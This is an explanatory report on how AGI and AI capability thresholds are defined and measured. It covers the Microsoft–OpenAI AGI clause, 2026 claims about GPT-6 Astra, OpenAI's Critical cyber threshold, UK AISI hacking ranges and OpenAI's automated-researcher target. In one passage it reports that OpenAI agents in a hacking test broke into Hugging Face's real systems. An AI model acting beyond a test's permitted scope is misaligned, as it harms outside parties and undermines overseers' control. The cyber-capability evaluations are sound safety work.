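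*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, December 2026) reported a score of 31.53% on the contest leaderboard for the test's second version. The entry combined the previous year's winner with a program that uses no neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models. Contest entries must run on limited hardware, so the test can still be hard for them even though large commercial models score above 90%.

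ARC Prize has been consistent about the purpose of its tests, so the accusation of moving goalposts applies better to people who treated a high score as AGI until a system achieved one. Even so, a government that had written the first version into a crash program's contract in 2019 would have had a precise target that outsiders could check, but could have ended up paying for a machine that solved colored-grid puzzles and was not AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests going back to Alan Turing's, concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

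ARC Prize's method suggests an end point, when nobody can devise a test that ordinary people pass and AI fails. But officials could not schedule that point, and they could never be sure they had reached it, because someone might later devise such a test.

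## The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause and the 2026 claims that AGI had arrived

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The companies tried to decide this using first a profit figure and then an expert panel, and in April 2026 they removed the question from their agreement without having answered it. That September, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same, and neither named a test for it.

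### From a mission statement to $100 billion

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition Narayanan and Kapoor later criticized. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the term through OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would end. Investors could therefore profit from what OpenAI built before AGI, while AGI itself would stay with an organization whose stated mission was to make it benefit everyone.

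A contract needs a tighter definition of AGI than a mission statement does, especially when the two sides want different answers. An early declaration would free OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while a late one would let Microsoft keep using the technology. OpenAI's board originally had sole power to declare AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Fortune (2025) describes this power as a possible way to end or change Microsoft's rights, and adds that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

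In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more concrete test, from documents that OpenAI gave its investors. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. OpenAI capped those investors' returns at the time, and the total was about $100 billion, according to the documents. Microsoft therefore could not lose its rights until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

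The $100 billion test was a sensible trigger for a contract with an investor, but it measured AI poorly. A narrow system that designed profitable drugs might be able to earn that much without matching people at anything else. A system as capable as any expert might earn far less if rivals sold something similar and drove down the price. The test was also less exact than it looked. According to The Information, OpenAI's systems needed only the ability to earn the money, and the wording set no period for earning it. A business making $5 billion a year would reach $100 billion in twenty years, and Microsoft and OpenAI could have argued over whether it already had the ability in its first year.

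### A panel to verify the declaration

That October, OpenAI (2025) announced terms under which it would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI did not name the panel's members or describe the test they would apply. According to Willison, the two companies jointly said on February 27, 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it had not changed. They had not published that definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel was supposed to assess a system's abilities or its profits.

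On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced another amendment, in a text that does not mention AGI at all.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No separate mention |
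| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |
| Developers' access to OpenAI's models | Only through Microsoft's cloud service until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Through any cloud provider |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman later confirmed this, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", according to Tech Trenches.

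### Why the companies dropped it

The threshold may have been unworkable. The companies started with a sentence that a court could hardly apply, added a dollar figure and then a panel, and abandoned the arrangement within seven years. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, remarks that even Microsoft and OpenAI could not agree on a definition, although their contract depended on one. This slightly overstates the case, since the companies' joint statement in February refers to a definition in the contract.

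The companies may also have wanted to know how long the payments would last. OpenAI gave flexibility, certainty and predictability as reasons in its announcement, and even a precise trigger would not have made the payments predictable. Suppose they had been due to stop on the day an OpenAI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open mathematical problem. Mathematicians could have checked the proof, but neither company could have predicted when it would arrive. The amendment also looks like an ordinary trade. OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud provider and a limit on what it owed. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

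The commercial explanation fits the timing better, because the companies had reaffirmed the definition only two months earlier. The October terms had also let Microsoft keep OpenAI's models and products after AGI, so probably its most valuable right no longer depended on the definition. Vagueness would still have added to the problem of an uncertain date, because the companies would likely have disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. It is hard to judge from outside how much this mattered to them, and the removal of the clause is only weak evidence that AGI cannot be defined.

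In the October terms, the companies agreed that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, thresholds of computing power would apply to Microsoft's models. The companies based this rule, which engineers would have to follow in their daily work, on a quantity that engineers can measure.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 129 days after the amendment. Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*, citing The Verge, quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In an exchange Siegler quotes from The New Stack, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual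 trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

He had been more reflective in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He also recalled how Turing had replaced the question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test people could run, but he offered no such test for AGI.

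The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman called the mechanism a detail. He cared whether the system learns and adapts as people would expect, even if it does so by writing notes to itself.

Days before the launch, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

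Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI also left out its own test of economic work, Tech Trenches notes, although the company defines AGI in economic terms. Among the published results that bear indirectly on that definition, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating work with many steps. Without human scores for comparison, these figures cannot show whether Astra outperforms people, as the charter's definition requires.

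Huang gave even less detail. He wrote "AGI has arrived" in a post on X, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, that mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. He also congratulated OpenAI and said another 400,000 chips were coming online. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had cited the popularity of AI agents.

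Both men had a commercial interest in their claims, though that doesn't make the claims wrong. Nvidia supplies the chips, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the Financial Times placed Astra's launch in the run-up to a planned stock market listing by OpenAI.

### Coffee, jobs and Nobel Prizes

On September 10 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests proposed over decades. Its list includes Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot explain. Another test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which requires machines to do the jobs people do for pay.

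The evidence for much of the comparison is incomplete. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models. It also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. A model without a body cannot pass the coffee test, which matters only if AGI has to include physical work.

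Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. The society points out that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily Astra's. A developer could own systems that together did everything people can do, though none was AGI by itself. A contract or a crash program would have to specify whether such a collection counted as AGI.

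Gary Marcus responded to Huang and Brockman by asking for a clear definition and convincing evidence, as UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* reports. He already had criteria from his 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, which listed ten tasks and had a deadline of the end of 2027. They agreed that a system able to do at least eight of the tasks would provide strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Some are everyday abilities, such as following the plot of a new film or learning an unfamiliar video game. Others are things very few people achieve, such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book or making a Nobel-caliber discovery. One task is to convert written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which is close to what OpenAI says Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof.

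The bet has an advantage over the statements by Brockman and Huang, because two people who expected different outcomes fixed the tasks and the pass mark in advance. But somebody would still have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-caliber, and Nobel committees often wait decades to recognize a discovery. Almost no one could do eight of the ten tasks, so a system could match an ordinary adult at everything and still fail.

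### Somewhere between 2023 and not yet

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AI reached AGI several years ago by some older definitions but still lacks essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes the first view. In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator can be superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models could be general though barely articulate.

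Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness judges intelligence by efficiency instead. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas today's models train on much of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped found AGI as a research field, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. Many definitions would count a machine that could do everything Goertzel can as AGI, so his objection must rest on his other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark.

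More tests of Astra would probably not lead these three to agree, because they differ on which property matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had predicted this kind of disagreement.

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in his newsletter One Useful Thing as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects, he judged it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

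On its first attempt and without public instructions, the model turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. In a research paper, it estimated that new company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when Britain raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked the model to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, but it didn't. A website it made about a famously hard literature course was accurate but joyless, and the model didn't identify the problem until he complained.

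Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This would be a problem for a program manager, because the last part of the target might be the hardest to specify. Mollick's own definition also leaves the end point open, since it uses "most" twice without giving a number.

### What followed from the claims

None of the laws or contracts discussed so far depended on what Brockman or Huang had said. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, whose decision would have affected the revenue-share payments. By September that trigger no longer existed. OpenAI had also written an AGI clause into its investment deal with Amazon, according to Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, which relays the Financial Times. It is unclear whether Brockman's remark about contractual triggers also referred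 to that deal.

Governments had not attached consequences to the term either. Brockman cited a US government review of Astra, but *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the review was voluntary and was not advance approval, and that Europe has no check before release. The Defense Department's committee on AGI works to calendar deadlines, so its duties stayed the same. Astra's abilities did affect its release, but under a different threshold. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the launch for more safety testing because of the model's cyber capabilities.

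OpenAI never formally declared AGI while doing so could have ended its payments to Microsoft, and Brockman welcomed the AGI era after that was no longer possible. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term that OpenAI can use without losing anything. A more charitable explanation is that Astra was much more capable than anything OpenAI had released by April. The two episodes don't show which explanation is right, because nobody ever had to defend a claim of AGI before the panel.

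### "We will know it when we see it"

People could disagree about AGI even if there is a real threshold, because they may recognize it only afterwards, as Brockman suggested when he imagined them looking back. If he is right that the threshold is crossed somewhere within three successive models, the range of uncertainty is narrow and would matter little to a historian.

Something similar happened in the history of the bomb. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Physicists understood what had happened only after Hahn and Strassmann found barium in neutron-bombarded uranium in 1938. The question could be settled in hindsight because chemists agreed on how to identify barium, and scientists accepted that its presence meant uranium nuclei had split.

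Researchers have no such test for AGI, and hindsight has not helped much so far. Three years after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, researchers still disagree about whether much stronger systems qualify. Three years is a short time, and large economic effects might eventually persuade the doubters. However, Narayanan and Kapoor are no longer sure that hindsight would help.

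A government could also do without agreement. US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart described his test for obscenity in 1964 as "I know it when I see it", and courts apply vague standards all the time because judges and juries have the authority to decide. An expert panel could have the same authority over AGI, but its verdict would depend heavily on who sat on it. A panel of Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel would probably vote two to one against Astra, and the two in the majority would give different reasons. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let a panel decide, but they replaced it with a date after six months.

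A government could still use hindsight to decide what to pay a contractor, by holding back part of the fee until a panel agreed, perhaps years later, that the system had been AGI. Until then, officials would have to decide every year whether to keep funding the work.

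## OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability

The threshold that did delay Astra's release concerned hacking. OpenAI had published it more than a year before declaring, in September 2026, that Astra had crossed it.

The threshold comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for AI capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI published the policy in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised version sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that accelerates AI research.

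### "Hardened" and "reasonably hardened"

Both cyber thresholds depend on what a model can do to hardened systems, which are systems whose owners have added extra protections. The Critical threshold also refers to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | The model creates a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent" |
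| Cyber wording | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | With tools, the model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention"; or it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a "high level desired goal" |
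| What OpenAI must do | Have safeguards in place before release, and security controls during development | Have safeguards during development too, and "halt further development" until it has specified them |

Applying these definitions doesn't require settling what intelligence is, and most of what an AI system can do is irrelevant to them. But they contain no numbers. OpenAI does not say how many systems are "many", or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI's earlier post *Strengthening cyber resilience* described the High level as including working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", which is close to the Critical wording. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold "pretty vague" and said the Critical one sounded "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing the revised policy, OpenAI announced that a model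 had reached the Critical threshold.

### Twenty-five days from suspicion to designation

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

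OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, designated Astra as Critical. It also reported that OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. The company had delayed larger training runs for future versions even longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

The threshold was only one reason for these delays. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the preliminary finding about Astra as reasons for strengthening safeguards. It is hard to say how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI.

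OpenAI also never stopped all work on Astra, although the 2025 policy requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. When it designated Astra Critical in September, it also announced that it considered its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model without safeguards it judged good enough.

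OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Most customers therefore received a model that would rarely do the kind of work that had led OpenAI to designate it Critical.

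### A browser, an operating system and an outside test

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI doubted the result because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

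OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra two real targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety but could not offer it ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra succeeded against the operating system within 12 hours.

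The security company Irregular tested Astra separately. On a set of 226 challenges using real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the largest improvement on the easy challenges, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

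A strict reader could have argued from this evidence that Astra fell short of the threshold. OpenAI's experts had tested two targets, which is not obviously "many", and Irregular's finding suggests that the best-protected systems were still safe. The experts had also intervened once, to point Astra at the official browser. In its summary of the threshold, however, OpenAI wrote "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy than "without human intervention".

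The policy allows this latitude by directing OpenAI to use test results along with "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". For several biology tests, the system card gives a provisional score that would suggest the Critical level, but it gives no such score for the cyber tests. An outsider could not have worked out from Astra's complete cyber results whether OpenAI would call the model Critical.

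OpenAI alone was responsible for the decision. Under the 2025 policy, a Safety Advisory Group appointed by OpenAI's leadership reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's October 2025 terms with Microsoft required an independent panel to verify AGI, but this designation needed no such verification. Still, the designation is more credible than Brockman's remark that AGI had arrived, because it committed the company to burdensome restrictions. OpenAI might also have gained from being known for the most capable model, though it could have had that publicity without the delays.

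### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has a simpler test: whether a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the simulation, called "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Developer | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
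| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | OpenAI | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | OpenAI | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026, and AISI reported the newer version's result in May. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026).

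Even with a pass-or-fail test, officials must decide how often a model has to pass. If a model has an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts in the simulation, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the first failure might alert the security team.

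AISI had planted the route through The Last Ones and left the network weakly defended. It then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The typical run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

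This result provides outside support for OpenAI's decision three months earlier. AISI gave the models only a goal, and they devised new techniques to reach it, which is close to the second part of the Critical definition. But the support is limited. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including the absence of human defenders, a security feature that AISI had to turn off, and a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also removed the models' usual cyber safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

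OpenAI amended Astra's system card several times in September without withdrawing the Critical designation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded to AISI's findings by saying that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

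### Could a state order this capability?

This history is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a crash program. OpenAI wrote down a narrow threshold before any of its models had reached it, kept the wording nearly the same, and changed its plans when it thought Astra was close. The claims that AGI had arrived led to no comparable change.

A defense ministry could write a more exact requirement. It might build a secret copy of an adversary's network, employ a skilled team to defend it, and ask for a system that breaks in on nine of ten attempts. The contractor could not train on the network beforehand, and the ministry could check the result itself, as the US Army did with gun-laying radar at Fort Monroe. Martin and Halina's exception for single tasks would cover such a program.

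The ministry might not need a crash program, though. OpenAI and Anthropic built general-purpose models for paying customers, and those models turned out to be good at hacking. A government could perhaps buy most of what it wanted and fund its own work on getting past people who are watching the network, a skill AISI did not test.

### The burden of proof

A developer can treat a danger threshold as met when it cannot rule the danger out, but a deliverable has to be shown to work. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. That was sensible, since a false alarm would cause some delay and a missed danger could do enormous damage. A government buying a weapon would want evidence that it worked before making the final payment.

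The two also call for different measurements. The 2025 policy treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. A tester judging danger therefore wants to know the most a model could do in the wrong hands, while the buyer of a weapon wants to know how reliably it works in ordinary use and would count Kimi K3's nine failures against the model.

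Development also does not end when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI resumed training and was selling a stronger model within three months. The 2025 policy has no cyber level above Critical, so GPT-6 Astra and a successor that solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time would get the same rating.

Defenders will also try to make the achievement obsolete. OpenAI asked Astra to write patches for the flaws it had found and reported the flaws to the software's makers, so those attacks should stop working. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to find and fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. A ministry that wrote "hardened" into a contract would be setting a target that its adversaries were changing, whereas nothing the Germans did could change the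 critical mass of uranium-235.

Rivals may catch up quickly too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best models anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the large advances of April 2026. Kimi K3's single success in July is an early sign that they might, although the model was far behind the leaders. By comparison, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. A lead of a few months could still be enough for one planned operation, but it would be a poor result for a program meant to secure a lasting advantage.

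Reaching the Critical threshold for cyber is weak evidence of general intelligence. Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional Critical marks on all the biology tests, and its score on a test of debugging AI research was below even the High level in that field. Astra is a general-purpose model, but the cyber definition does not require one. A program that aimed only at AISI's ranges could train a specialized model that was useless for anything else, much as Cognizant's researchers trained a small model that could solve only colored-grid puzzles.

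## OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target is limited to one job and has a date, so it looks much more like a deliverable than AGI does. Aschenbrenner's case for a government program also depends on automating AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached an intermediate goal, an "automated research intern", though it had defined the goal and judged the result itself.

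### One occupation instead of all of them

AGI covers almost everything people do with their minds, which is too much to capture in a short list of tasks. AI research, by contrast, is a single occupation whose employers keep detailed electronic records of the work. The research organization Epoch AI has divided an AI laboratory's work into more than 60 tasks, according to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report. The tasks fall into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running experiments, analyzing the results, and communicating them.

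Some of the job is also easy to check. If an agent proposes a faster way to train a small language model, anyone can run the training and time it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks like this. Agents have also become good at reproducing published results from the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems' scores on one test of this skill rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

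An automated AI researcher is attractive mainly because it might go on to build whatever else people want, so a government would not have to choose in advance between codebreaking and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, says that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help to solve alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and strengthen defenses against dangerous AI. The post also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. On the day the post came out, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that this seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI" (Willison 2026).

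### "Legitimate", "fully automated" or supervised

OpenAI has described the target differently at different times. Altman announced it in an October 2025 livestream, which TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes. The following March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported that the company had made the project its "North Star" for the next few years. OpenAI described the target most cautiously in its September post.

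| Date | Goal for September 2026 | Goal for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An "intern-level AI research assistant" | A "legitimate AI researcher" |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that take a person a few days | A fully automated research system made up of many agents |
| September 2026 | An "automated research intern" that works "under human direction" | An "automated AI researcher" that can "work under human supervision" |

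"Legitimate" sets no criterion. "Fully automated" suggests that nobody has to step in, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Heaven that he envisioned "a whole research lab in a data center". "Under human supervision" could mean that a person approves the final report or corrects the system every hour. The September wording would be by far the easiest to satisfy for a company that wanted to announce success in March 2028.

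OpenAI has a respectable reason for the change, since it admits in its post that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing the same day that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". Supervision may therefore be part of what OpenAI wants to build, and the wording may not be an attempt to lower the standard. But outsiders already expect more than the post promises. Kahn expects the 2028 system to set its own research questions, and TechRadar expects OpenAI to release it to the public.

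### What the intern can do

OpenAI defines an intern as a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive, so an agent that completed one such task in ten, with a researcher correcting it throughout, would arguably qualify. Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

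In the most widely reported measurement, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday by mid-August. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output, but Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that it measures only how long the agents ran. An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them come to 24.8 hours, which four agents running in parallel would accumulate in a little over six hours. Those hours count even if the researcher throws away the results, and a slower agent would raise the figure.

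OpenAI also measured how often the agents succeeded. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded much of the most open-ended work, because success at such work is hard to judge.

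A November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents succeed without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. At 35% per task, an agent working alone would finish about 1.5% of three-day projects made up of four of these longer tasks, if each task had to succeed the first time. The real figure should be higher because agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but success on tasks of several hours is weak evidence about tasks of several days.

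The rates also varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
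| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The Russian report adds that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some staff from the first stage of training said they had developed ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones.

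The agents may still be useful. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's members or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The sacrifice was hypothetical, but the answers are a better measure of the agents' value than the number of hours they run. They also fit the idea of an intern, who can be worth having without being able to do the researcher's job.

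### Claude "leads" a quarter of the work

Anthropic has tried to measure how far AI has taken over its research and development. Its index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

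In August 2026, Anthropic put 26% of its AI R&D at the "leads" level, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how people and AI did the work in each category, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the automation levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

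The result is sensitive to how the grader separates "close direction" from "supervision". Nearly two-thirds of the work was at AL3, one level below "leads", so a slightly more generous grader could have reported a much higher figure. For the same reason, the share could rise very quickly even if Claude improved at a steady rate, because many tasks would reach "leads" at about the same time.

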